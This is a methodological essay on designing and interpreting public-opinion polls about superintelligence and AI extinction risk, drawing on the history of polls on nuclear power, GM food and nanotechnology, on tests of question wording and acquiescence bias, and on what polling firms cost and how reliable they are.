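American pollsters have asked about nuclear power for half a century, long enough to show which findings lasted. The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 prompted more than forty polls by the following January. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* compares them. In polls by the Harris firm, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point just after it. The lead recovered to 19 points in August, disappeared for a while in the autumn when a government commission reported on the accident, and was 12 points in January. A client who polled only in April 1979 would have reported a collapse in support, but about half of the drop reversed within a year.

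When pollsters let people say they hadn't made up their minds, about one in three did. The wording of the safety question could also change opposition by 40 points. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 21% to 26% objected to new licences if the government insisted on better safety standards.

Opinion on nuclear power has turned out to be more changeable than some experts thought. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, the sociologist Eugene Rosa argued in about 2001 that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had hardened opposition, which had hardly changed since. A March 1999 poll found 60% against building more plants. (IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports him saying almost the opposite, that Chernobyl had little effect and that opposition grew with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe.) Gallup's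 *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* puts support for using nuclear energy at 57% in 1994, 62% in 2010 and 61% in 2025, but a majority was opposed in 2016. Gallup finds that support has generally been higher when oil is expensive, which has little to do with reactor safety.

Opposition to a nearby nuclear plant lasted longer. In Gallup's polls, it rose from 45% in 1976 to 60% just after Three Mile Island and 73% after Chernobyl. On a slightly different question, it was 63% in 2001 and still 53% in March 2026 (Gallup, 2026). People may hold this view more firmly because a reactor down the road is easier to picture than a national energy policy. Superintelligence has no obvious local equivalent, though asking about a data centre in the respondent's town might come close.

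Polls on nuclear power still disagree widely. The American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025) lists four from 2024 and 2025 in which support was 72%, 61%, 59% and 40%. In the Bisconti Research poll, which found 72% support, supporters and opponents add up to 100%. Savanta's poll in 23 states found 40% in favour and 27% against, leaving a third on neither side. The questions and samples differed as well, but much of the gap probably comes from how the pollsters treated people without a view.

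### Genetically modified food and nanotechnology

The European Union's Eurobarometer surveys measured opinion on biotechnology seven times between 1991 and 2010. The last survey covered 30,800 people in 32 countries, according to the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010). Times Higher Education's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*, an extract from an earlier report in the series, shows that optimism about biotechnology fell steeply from 1991 to 1999 and had fully recovered by 2005. Someone who extended the trend in 1999 would have wrongly predicted lasting opposition to the whole field.

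Resistance to genetically modified (GM) food lasted, however. The 2005 report calls it the exception among new technologies and finds no sign that it came from a wider distrust of science. So pollsters could not infer opinion on GM food from a poll on "biotechnology", just as they cannot infer opinion on superintelligence from a poll on "AI".

According to *Eurobarometer* (2010), a Greenpeace text on that year's survey, 63% of people who had heard of GM food were concerned about its effects on health, compared with 44% of those who hadn't. Learning about GM food may have made people worry, but worried people may also pay more attention to the subject. Even after years of argument about GM food, 58% of people in a 2008 British survey cited by SeedQuest, an industry news site, were neutral or had no opinion.

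Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, was even less familiar. The European Commission (2010) reported that 55% of Europeans had never heard of it. When asked about its effects, 40% said they didn't know, according to a summary on Nanowerk. Optimism about it rose between 2002 and 2005 but had fallen by 2010, mainly because more people expected it to make things worse. Because so many people hadn't heard of nanotechnology, neither change is good evidence of what the public would think once it knew more.

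In a 2009 experiment, Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and colleagues gave some Americans a short, balanced account of nanotechnology's possible risks and benefits, and gave others no information. Among those given no information, people with different cultural values had similar views. The account made people who valued free markets and individual responsibility more favourable to nanotechnology, and people who valued equality and community more worried about it. So a client can't assume that today's opinions on superintelligence, or the present level of agreement between the parties, will last through a long public debate.

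### Separating real opinions from guesses

The simplest remedy is to offer a "don't know" answer. Schuman and Presser found that this typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 points. It also changes the reported level of support. Suppose 65% want a ban and 35% don't when everyone has to choose. If a fifth of each side would rather say "don't know", the result becomes 52% to 28%, although nobody has changed their mind. Two polls are therefore comparable only if both treated "don't know" the same way.

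Some people who say "don't know" do have an opinion. In a national survey on wind energy that Smith cites, 45% of those who gave this answer were torn between the two sides. Others say it just to finish sooner. A pollster can offer both "I haven't heard enough to say" and "I can see both sides" to separate the uninformed from the torn, whom a campaigner would approach quite differently.

Pollsters can use knowledge questions to gauge how much people know about the subject they are giving opinions on. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, for example, included a quiz on AI. In a 1978 Gallup poll, 96% of Americans had an opinion on the importance of a balanced federal budget, but 25% didn't know whether the budget was balanced and only 3% knew the rough size of the deficit. Still, people can hold real opinions about things they know little about. Smith points out that a believer in free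 markets can oppose raising the minimum wage without knowing what it is. Similarly, someone can object to building machines that nobody can control without knowing how a language model works. Pollsters should therefore keep uninformed respondents in the results and use the knowledge questions to compare them with informed ones.

It also helps to ask how strongly people feel. In Bisconti's 2025 poll, 72% of respondents favoured nuclear energy, but only 29% strongly favoured it and 6% strongly opposed it. The other 65% were only somewhat for or against, and might switch after an accident or a rise in the price of oil. Opposition to a local plant was firmer. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), 53% of respondents opposed one, including 34% who were strongly opposed.

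Respondents may also misunderstand what a question is about. HuffPost gave respondents a list of descriptions of the Public Affairs Act. The most popular, chosen by 11%, was an attempt to reduce lavish fundraisers by politicians, and 64% weren't sure. An open-ended question, which people answer in their own words, can pick up misunderstandings that the pollster didn't think to list. For example, a pollster could ask people to say in a few words what "superintelligence" means to them before giving a definition. If half of them describe ChatGPT, the definition needs to explain clearly how superintelligence differs from it.

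### Briefing people before asking them

A pollster can also teach respondents about the subject first. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation did this in *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 1,202 adults from several opt-in panels in July and August 2025. The survey took about 20 minutes and covered policies one by one, including a proposal to require new AI programs to pass tests before companies or agencies use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job.

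1. Respondents read about what AI can do and why some people are worried, including the fear that highly capable AI could escape human control and the view that this fear is exaggerated.
2. They read a description of the proposed tests.
3. They read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in turn, and rated how convincing each one was.
4. They read the proposal again, rated it from 0 to 10 and said whether they favoured it.

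In the end, 79% were in favour and 20% against. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each opposing argument convincing. For one pair of arguments the figures were 84% and 64%, so at least 48% of respondents (84 + 64 − 100) must have found both convincing. They may have seen merit on both sides, or they may have been inclined to call any argument convincing.

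The method is a fair way to find out what people think of a policy they have never heard of, and the briefing gave opponents the last word. But writing a balanced briefing is hard. One supporting argument described people who lost wages and homes after a computer wrongly accused them of fraud, while the opposing arguments mostly concerned costs, innovation and bureaucracy. People are likely to remember that story longer. *Effect of Contextual Information on Survey Response*, a 2023 paper on digital surveys, notes that studies have repeatedly found opinions shifting towards the context a pollster supplies.

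The main drawback of briefing people is that they no longer represent the public. The 79% is an estimate of what Americans would think after reading a briefing and ten arguments about the proposal, which almost none of them will do. That may be useful to a legislator who expects a long debate on a bill, but a candidate who wants to know how people will vote next month needs the opinions of people who haven't been briefed. The survey also can't show how much the briefing changed people's opinions, because respondents were asked about the proposal only afterwards. A client can solve both problems by briefing a random half of the sample and publishing the results for each half.

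### How familiar AI is in 2026

Non-attitudes have become less of a problem in polls about AI in general. YouGov found in early 2026 that 63% of American adults had used AI. In the summer of 2025, 69% of the Maryland respondents had already read or heard "a lot" or "some" about recent developments in AI, and 65% had about the concerns. Only 9% had heard nothing about the developments. A pollster who asks about chatbots in schools can expect most people to know what a chatbot is.

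People can be familiar with a subject without knowing much about it. Nearly everyone had heard of Three Mile Island within weeks of the accident, but in a poll of the Rocky Mountain states a week after it, only 23% considered themselves well informed. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar gap in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. About 53% had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, yet 18% agreed that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is well written, and another 31% neither agreed nor disagreed. Half of the sample called AI "somewhat beneficial" for society, the middle of five answers, which could mean they had mixed feelings or no opinion.

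None of these figures measures familiarity with superintelligence. People who use a chatbot learn that it is handy and makes mistakes, but not what a machine far more capable than any human would do. The experience may also mislead them, since someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a book title may find it hard to take superintelligence seriously. Similarly, long after most Europeans had heard of GM food, a Eurobarometer survey found little concern about genome editing but also little awareness of it, as the campaign group GMWatch noted.

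News coverage of extinction risk in autumn 2026 has probably helped people form opinions about superintelligence, because some ideas need very little explanation. Converse observed that in 1960 the news that John F. Kennedy was Catholic reached almost everyone and influenced even the least informed voters, while more complicated political information did not. The idea that AI could kill everyone is about as simple. Polls in late 2026 are therefore more likely to record real opinions on whether superintelligence is dangerous, or whether anyone should build it, than on licensing rules or the terms of a treaty.

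A client can test whether respondents have an opinion by asking the same people twice, as Converse did. A standing panel makes it easy to put the main question to several hundred respondents again a month later. Converse guessed that 18 in 20 members of Congress would stay on the same side of an issue for two years. If about that many respondents stay on the same side about superintelligence, most of them have an opinion. If only 13 in 20 do, and nothing dramatic has happened in between, the client should be very careful about telling the press what the public wants.

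## Wording questions about superintelligence

People without a settled opinion are easily influenced by how a question is asked, so small choices in a poll about superintelligence can have large effects on the results. The pollster has to decide how to describe superintelligence, which arguments to mention and which answers to offer. Many of the useful tests of these choices date from 2023, when several polls asked about pausing AI and about extinction.

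### Definitions, from one line to a page

The shortest definitions compare the machine with a person. In March 2023 Public First (2023), a British polling firm, asked 2,052 American adults when an AI "as smart as a human" was likely to exist, and what an AI would have to do to count as one. *What does the public think about AI?*, the firm's report on the poll (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023), gives the most popular answer as holding a conversation (47%), which ChatGPT could already do. Asked which animal came closest in intelligence to the most advanced AI of the day, 29% chose a human adult and 10% chose a dog. Many people may therefore take "smarter than a human" to mean little more than a better chatbot.

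"Smarter" is ambiguous too. In an August 2023 Axios and Morning Consult poll, 34% said humans were smarter than AI and 22% said AI was smarter. AI Impacts suspects that some respondents were thinking of intelligence in the abstract rather than of any existing program.

GovAI's 2018 definition, a machine that beats the median person at almost every economically relevant task, is more exact. But it directs attention to jobs, and it is easier to meet than it seems. The median person cannot perform surgery, so a machine could beat that person and still be a terrible surgeon. Tegmark's 2017 phrase, "far beyond human level", makes the gap clear but doesn't specify what the machine could do.

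Bryson Gillette used much longer descriptions in its 2025 poll. It described "Expert-level AI" as performing as well as skilled human experts and gave seven examples, such as treating patients and teaching university courses. It described "Superhuman AI" as significantly exceeding the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The six examples of superhuman AI included scientific discoveries far beyond human researchers, better management of global shipping, and AI that designs even better AI.

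A careful reader of that list won't mistake superhuman AI for ChatGPT, but some of it also encourages worry. One example was planning that can "outmaneuver human organizations", such as in a military campaign. Respondents also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks. Respondents are likely to think about conflict and urgency after reading this, before they answer any questions.

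Of the respondents, 56% thought expert-level AI should never be developed, or only once people had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. For superhuman AI the figure was 64%. The difference may reflect the tone of the two descriptions as well as their content, since the first mentioned "significant risks" and the second "extreme risks". Respondents didn't simply repeat what they had read, though, since few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. To measure how much a long description matters, a client could give half of the sample one sentence and the other half the full page.

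Some pollsters also worry about words that make AI sound human. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of its respondents expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities put that share at 48% and suggested that Monmouth's description might be one reason for the difference.

The description of AI probably explains little of the gap between the Monmouth and Rethink Priorities results. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked people about AI before and after they read several pages about it. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think", while others read the same text with "mechanisms" instead. The human-like language made no substantial difference to their views on job losses, losing control of AI or its effect on society.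 Views did shift in another group, who read articles about the dangers of AI. The two polls also differed in method, as Monmouth polled by phone and offered fewer answer choices. Both asked, in nearly the same words, whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs. Monmouth found 55% in favour and Rethink Priorities 70%. Because the results differed by 15 points on such similar wording, it is risky to attribute other gaps between the polls to a single phrase.

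### Tests of the pause question

In spring 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. On April 3, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults about the letter and the signers' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Of those polled, 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it.

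The question gave only one side of the argument. YouGov therefore tried three versions the following week, each on a random third of 1,000 adult citizens:

| What respondents read before the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 22% |
| The letter and its fears, as in the first poll | 61% | 19% |
| The letter, its fears and its critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

(AI Impacts gives 58% and 23% for the plain version.) YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. The poll does count against a large effect, but each version had only about 330 respondents. With a typical design effect, two versions would have to differ by about 9 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. All three groups had also just answered questions about whether AI, nuclear weapons and seven other things might end humanity, so even the people who read nothing about the letter had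 already been thinking about extinction.

The largest change was between two polls that both used the original wording. Support fell from 69% to 61% in about a week, slightly more than chance would readily produce. YouGov notes that the first poll came soon after the letter. The second poll also sampled citizens instead of all adults, and different questions came before this one.

Rethink Priorities wrote a more cautious version later that April. Its question referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and added that others disagreed. The poll estimated 51% support and 25% opposition, with 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know. YouGov's balanced version left almost as many people undecided, so the neutral option wasn't the main reason for the lower support. Among those who took a side, support was 67% in Rethink Priorities' poll and 75% in YouGov's. Rethink Priorities thinks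 its more neutral framing may explain the difference, but its respondents also came from a different panel.

In all these versions the proposal itself stayed the same, a short pause on unspecified kinds of AI. Changing the proposal has a much larger effect. In July 2023 AIPI, which campaigns for caution, put several questions about slowing AI to the same 1,001 voters. The results are in AI Impacts' list:

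| Position | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Go "slowly and deliberately" instead of speeding up (asked after brief arguments) | 82% | 8% |
| Slow down development and deployment instead of going faster | 72% | 12% |
| It would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly | 62% | 26% |
| A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

Because the same people answered all four questions, differences in the sample can't explain the 33-point range. Support was lower for the firmer proposals, and lowest for the only one that mentioned the law. A campaigner could quote the first figure and an AI company the last without either of them misreporting the poll.

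Adding a middle answer also makes a great difference. In March 2023 Public First let people choose to keep developing AI at about the same pace, and 39% did, while 33% wanted to slow down and 11% to accelerate. In the same poll, 24% called banning new AI research a good idea and 48% a bad one. Weeks later YouGov found large majorities for a pause, but pausing some AI research for six months is a far less drastic step than banning all of it.

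### One sentence about extinction, three results

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Within two months, three polls had asked Americans whether they agreed.

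| | YouGov, June | Rethink Priorities, June | AIPI, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,000 | 2,407 adults | 1,001 voters |
| Agree | 55% | 59% | 70% |
| Disagree | 18% | 26% | 11% |
| Neither, or not sure | 27% | 15% | 19% |
| Agree, among those who took a side | 75% | 69% | 86% |

The last row reverses the order of the first two polls. Rethink Priorities found more agreement than YouGov only because fewer of its respondents were undecided. Rethink Priorities recruited its sample from Prolific, whose members are used to answering researchers' questions, and randomized whether the scale began with agreement or disagreement.

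AIPI's higher figure is harder to explain. YouGov did the fieldwork for both polls, but AIPI's surveyed voters instead of the general public, and its questionnaire also covered fear of AI, accidental catastrophes and threats to the human race. If respondents read those questions first, they would have been thinking about danger when they reached the statement. The Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) summarises the poll as evidence that policymakers must legislate, which is what AIPI was founded to argue. Since the population, the sponsor and the surrounding questions all changed, nobody can say how much each contributed to the 15-point difference.

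Who answers can matter even more than the wording. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put the same sentence to people attending a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Before the talk, 93% agreed, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates that the paper cites.

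The sentence also makes a poor survey question, because it combines a claim about danger with a claim about priorities. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, published by Rethink Priorities, Moss and Sleegers (2023) examined the reasons people gave for disagreeing. The most common reason, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems such as climate change mattered more. Only 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and some of them thought AI posed other risks. Agreement is just as hard to interpret. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million could still agree that governments should work to prevent it.

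### Asking how likely extinction is

Two polls from 2023 put the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction at 1% and at 15%. Public First asked in March about the risk that an advanced AI would cause human extinction in the next hundred years, and offered six estimates and a "don't know":

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% |
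| 1 in 2 | 7% |
| Over 1 in 2 | 7% |
| Don't know | 28% |

Of the 71% who gave an estimate, 48% chose a figure below 1 in 100 and another 15% chose 1 in 100, so the median was 1%. In June, Rethink Priorities asked people to give their own percentage for the chance of extinction by 2100. The median was 15% and the mean was 26%, although the most common answer was around 1%, and 13% of people answered zero.

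The answer choices are a likely cause of the gap. Half of the percentages Public First offered were 1% or lower, which suggests to an unsure person that a sensible answer is tiny. Someone who thought the chance was 4% had to choose 1% or 10%. People who have to supply their own percentage get no such hints, and those with no idea may settle on a round number such as 50. The different periods can't explain the gap, because Rethink Priorities asked about 77 years and got a higher estimate than Public First, which asked about 100. Other differences may have contributed, including the "don't know" option, the samples and the news coverage of extinction between March and June.

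Other pollsters divide the scale into bands. Kestin and Soares offered seven bands. The lowest was "under 5%" and five were above 20%, so someone who put the chance at 1 in 10,000 would tick the same box as someone who put it at 4%. Kestin and Soares also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the estimates. GovAI's *Appendix B*, the questionnaire from the 2018 survey, labels each band with words. It labels a 5% to 20% chance of a global disaster "unlikely", a word many people would not use for a 15% chance of everyone dying.

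When people answer in words such as "somewhat likely", the time limit in the question affects the results. In YouGov's April 2023 polling, which set no limit, 44% said AI was very or somewhat likely to end humanity. Rethink Priorities estimated that 22% thought this at least moderately likely within 50 years, and only 9% within ten. The figure is lower still when people have to choose between AI and other dangers. YouGov found 46% at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, but when Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

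Comparisons like this help readers interpret a worrying percentage. In the YouGov poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, but 25% said the same about an alien invasion, which makes the AI figure less dramatic than it sounds on its own.

A pollster who wants numerical estimates should let people give their own, allow "don't know", and publish the whole distribution. Anyone citing the results should check whether a percentage refers to everyone asked or only to those who gave an opinion. Dupont and colleagues report that 26% of those who expressed an opinion saw at least a 10% chance of extinction, but the firm's own table shows that 26% is the share of everyone asked, and that the share among people with an opinion was 37%.

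### Agreeing with whatever the statement says

Asking people whether they agree with a statement invites acquiescence bias, the tendency to answer "agree", "yes" or "true" whatever the statement says. In 2023 the political scientists Seth Hill and Molly Roberts published a test of how large this bias can be. They wrote 53 items in two opposite forms, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and "Pope Francis did not endorse Donald Trump", and showed each respondent one form at random. If people answered only from their beliefs, the share agreeing with the first form would match the share disagreeing with the second.

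On all but one item, more people appeared to hold a belief when they could express it by agreeing with a statement than when they had to reject the opposite statement. For example, 64% agreed that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Hillary Clinton emails in October 2016, but 22% rejected the opposite statement.

Hill and Roberts also proposed a correction. If the bias is equally strong in both directions, the average of the two results removes it:

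- corrected belief: (64 + 22) / 2 = 43%
- bias in each version: (64 − 22) / 2 = 21 points

A later replication found much less bias in a better sample. In August 2025 other researchers repeated part of the experiment on the marketplace that had supplied the original American sample and on a panel with stricter quality control. The two forms differed by an average of 12 points on the marketplace and 5 on the better panel. After the researchers corrected a coding error affecting 14 people in the original data, the most educated respondents seemed to show the most bias, which contradicted decades of research. That pattern disappeared on the better panel, so careless or dishonest marketplace respondents had most likely claimed postgraduate degrees. Removing people who failed attention checks didn't fully solve the problem.

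Polls on AI contain hints of the same habit. In Bryson Gillette's poll, the people who knew least about AI supported heavily regulated development most and an immediate pause second. Yet 39% of them also supported unrestricted development, among the highest figures for any group.

Bias toward agreeing could be large enough to affect whether the extinction statement has a majority. If opposite wordings of a question give results 5 points apart, each is off by about 2.5 points, and if they are 12 points apart, each is off by about 6. Subtracting those amounts from YouGov's 55% leaves 52.5% or 49%. These are rough estimates, because the experiments mostly tested factual claims, not opinions about policy. When Rethink Priorities asked about the statement in two ways, 59% agreed with it and 58% supported it. The similar results don't rule out the bias, because saying "support" is also a way of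 agreeing.

The pollster can avoid most of the problem by offering two opposing statements and asking which comes closer to the respondent's view. If a client insists on an agree-or-disagree question, the pollster should give half the sample the reverse of the statement.

### Missing the word "ban"

Pollsters often save space with a grid, in which one question at the top applies to a list of items below. YouGov tested this format with a question about bans on 2,452 people in early 2025. A third saw the question "Do you support or oppose a ban on each of the following" above a list that included TikTok, transgender athletes in college sports, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) initiatives. Another third saw the same question with "ban" in bold and underlined. The rest saw the word in each row instead of in the question at the top.

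With the ordinary grid, 60% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans supported a ban on DEI initiatives, the opposite of the expected pattern. When the row included the word "ban", support was 14% among Democrats and 78% among Republicans. Bold type had no significant effect. Many respondents evidently read only the rows and answered whether they liked DEI.

A short calculation shows how many. Suppose that the version with "ban" in the row measures real opinion, and that people who miss the word answer about DEI itself. If m is the share who miss it, then for Democrats:

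14 × (1 − m) + 86 × m = 60

This makes m about 64%. The same calculation for Republicans gives 70%. If 65% of the public wanted to ban superintelligence and 65% of respondents missed the word, an ordinary grid would show only minority support for a ban, at 45.5% (0.35 × 65 + 0.65 × 35).

The error might be smaller for superintelligence, because people with strong feelings about DEI react to the name at once. But it is safer to ask about a ban in a separate question and to put the word "ban" in the answer option.

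### What people picture when they read "AI"

Respondents who read every word of a question may still have different things in mind when they answer. In 2025 an Ipsos poll found Americans split 42% to 41% on whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Pew Research Center found the same year that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, repeated the Ipsos question with 500 American adults, then had an AI interviewer ask them what they had been thinking about.

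Most respondents had pictured tools like ChatGPT, and 64% had considered only how AI affects individuals. In that group, 62% thought the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs and surveillance, 31% thought the benefits were greater and 39% disagreed.

Second Raven concludes that this explains the contradiction between the two polls. It may explain some of the contradiction, but Second Raven didn't repeat the Pew question, so it can't show that Pew's respondents were thinking about society. People who already dislike AI may also be more likely to bring up its effects on society. Second Raven also used the same wording as the Ipsos poll but got a result of 50% to 20%, so something other than wording halved the share who disagreed.

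Most people think of a chatbot when they read "AI", and judge it by whether it helps them. Someone asked about banning "advanced AI" may therefore worry about losing a tool they use at work. A poll question about superintelligence should say plainly that it concerns something far beyond today's chatbots.

### The slaughterhouse polls

High support for a ban can also come from people who haven't considered what it would mean. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, an American think tank, found that almost half of US adults supported banning slaughterhouses, and about as many supported banning factory farming. Most of these people presumably ate meat. When Rethink Priorities repeated the research with closer questioning, support was about 15%.

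Sceptics mention these polls whenever a survey finds that the public wants to stop AI. A researcher at Rethink Priorities has replied that the gap should be smaller for AI, for two reasons. A ban on slaughterhouses would take away something that most respondents buy every week, whereas a pause on AI would not. People may also support animal welfare in a survey to look kind, and there is less pressure to do that with AI. Rethink Priorities tried to check for such pressure in its April 2023 poll by asking people to guess how many others thought extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, close to the 9% who said so themselves, which suggests that few were hiding their views.

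The first reason is weaker than it was in 2023, since far more people now use AI and a ban could deprive them of future improvements. A pollster can test how much this matters by naming something respondents would lose under a ban. In AIPI's results, 82% favored going slowly and 49% favored a legally enforced pause, which suggests that support for a ban would fall somewhat but not to the level of the slaughterhouse polls.

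### Rewriting a loaded question

Suppose a campaign group sends a polling firm this draft:

*Do you agree that the government should ban reckless tech companies from building superintelligent AI, which leading experts warn could wipe out humanity?*

A fair version takes more words:

*Some companies are trying to build AI that would be far better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. It would be far more capable than today's chatbots. Supporters say it could solve major scientific problems and end scarcity. Critics say people might be unable to control it, and it could cause human extinction. Which of these comes closest to your view?*

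- *The government should ban companies from building this kind of AI.*
- *The government should let companies build it only after they have shown that people can control it.*
- *The government should let companies build it without having to show this first.*
- *I haven't heard enough to say.*
- *I've heard enough, but I can't decide.*

The reasons for the changes are as follows.

1. "Do you agree" has gone because some people agree with anything. Each position is now an answer in its own right.
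2. "Reckless" has gone because it tells respondents what to think of the companies before they answer.
3. A definition replaces "superintelligent AI", which some people have never heard. The sentence about chatbots is there because most people otherwise picture ChatGPT.
4. "Leading experts warn" lends authority to one side, so the new version attributes the arguments to supporters and critics.
5. Both sides now get two arguments of similar strength. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 67% considered solving scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said so of ending scarcity. Loss of control and extinction were each a good reason not to develop it for 66%.
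6. The word "ban" is in the answer itself, where people are less likely to miss it.
7. The second answer is for people who would accept superintelligence under conditions. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 30% said superhuman AI should never be developed and about 34% wanted proof of safety and control first. A yes-or-no question would force the second group to choose a side, and the client could then count them as supporters of a permanent ban.
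8. The last two answers separate people who know too little from people who are torn.

The firm should show a random half of the sample the supporters' argument first and the other half the critics' argument first. It should also reverse the order of the three policies for half the sample, and ask this question before any others about the dangers or benefits of AI.

A follow-up question can test how firm the answers are. The pollster could ask people who chose the ban whether they would still want it if it delayed new medical treatments by ten years. People who would let companies build without proof could be asked whether they would still do so if independent experts saw a one in ten chance of losing control. The client should publish the answers to the first question as the main result and the follow-up answers beside them, with the full wording of both questions.

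## Hiring a polling firm or running the survey yourself

Hiring a professional firm is usually safer than running the survey yourself, but some firms do poor work, and a skilled researcher can buy nearly the same sample without hiring one.

### What a good firm adds

A firm mainly sells access to people it already knows something about. YouGov's *US Public Affairs Omnibus*, a survey on which clients can buy single questions, comes with each respondent's education, party, ideology and recent presidential vote, so the client doesn't have to pay to ask about them. A firm with its own panel can also compare a member's answers with their answers from a year earlier, which a newcomer running one survey can't do. An established firm will also have past questions and results to compare with new ones, and a weighting scheme it has tried out on elections.

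Good pollsters also argue with their clients about wording. *Accidentally Leading Respondents*, by the pollster cauldronllc, explains that organisations devoted to one issue get so used to their own vocabulary that neutral wording can feel hostile to them. Its example is a poll for the Institute for Middle East Understanding Policy Project that asked people who had voted for Joe Biden in 2020 but not for Kamala Harris in 2024 what had mattered most to them. The choices included "the economy", "healthcare" and "ending Israel's violence in Gaza". The Gaza option came first, with 29%, and cauldronllc suspects that its stronger language showed respondents which answer the pollster wanted. An AI safety group would make the same mistake if it listed "jobs", "privacy" and "stopping AI from killing everyone" as priorities to choose from.

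However, cauldronllc admits that a pollster doesn't always have enough leverage to refuse a client's wording. A client who wants honest figures can fix this by agreeing at the start that the firm has the final say on how the questions are worded.

A well-known firm also has a reputation to lose. For example, 50+1, which compiles averages of election polls, has banned Rasmussen Reports from its database. But a good election record, while it shows that a firm can assemble a balanced sample, is much weaker evidence that the firm asks fair questions about AI, because no vote count can test a poll on superintelligence.

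### Firms that changed their methods or made up their results

A well-known polling firm may have changed its methods. According to Pew Research Center's *How Public Polling Has Changed in the 21st Century* (2023), 61% of national pollsters used different methods in 2022 than in 2016, so a firm's past successes may have come from a method it no longer uses. Many firms have no track record. By late summer 2026, 50+1 had added 65 new pollsters to its database for the current election cycle, a number it considers normal, though some were older firms that had only just asked a question it tracks.

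Some pollsters have behaved much worse. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why polling chaos could create big problems for American politics* (2026) describes a firm that polled Florida's primary for governor and moved some respondents from the candidate they had chosen to another. The firm admitted this and said the first results "did not align with our read of the race". The article, which first appeared in the New York Times, quotes John Anzalone, who polled for Biden, as saying "There is no polling cop."

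In August 2026 a company called Median Strategies published three polls without interviewing anyone. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the mayor of Los Angeles shared one that showed her 12 points ahead, a few days before the company confessed. The main independent poll databases had left all three out. Two of them explained that Median hadn't published basic facts, such as who ran it, and hadn't answered their questions. But Mary Radcliffe, who screens polls for one of these databases, conceded that a better liar could have made up plausible answers.

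Fabrication seems rare. Clients are more likely to find an honest firm that asks whatever it is paid to ask, or one that buys its respondents from the same suppliers other pollsters use. The University of Iowa's survey centre, for example, gets its national samples from Verasight. Rethink Priorities ran its 2023 polls on AI without a polling firm, using respondents from Prolific and its own statistical model.

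### What the options cost

The cheapest way to use a professional firm is an omnibus, a survey that several clients share, each paying for their own questions. NORC's *AmeriSpeak Omnibus* uses a panel recruited at random and costs $1,000 a question, with a minimum of three. YouGov's daily survey of its opt-in panel costs $300 plus $500 a question, and its politically balanced survey costs $1,500 plus $600 a question. RAND, a research institute with its own panels, charges $2,000 a question but interviews twice as many people. The University of Iowa's *SurveyHarvest* charges $225, but the university subsidizes it and only Iowa's researchers can use it.

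| Shared survey | Adults interviewed | Price of three simple questions |
|---|---|---|
| University of Iowa | 1,000 | $675 |
| YouGov, daily | 1,000 | $1,800 |
| NORC | 1,000 | $3,000 |
| YouGov, politically balanced | 1,000 | $3,300 |
| RAND | 2,000 | $6,000 |

Random recruitment is affordable for a short poll, though clients often assume it isn't. Three questions on NORC's randomly recruited panel cost less than three on YouGov's politically balanced survey and only $1,200 more than three on its daily survey. NORC's clients can send in questions every other Friday and get the results on Tuesday, whereas RAND runs its shared survey only in April and October.

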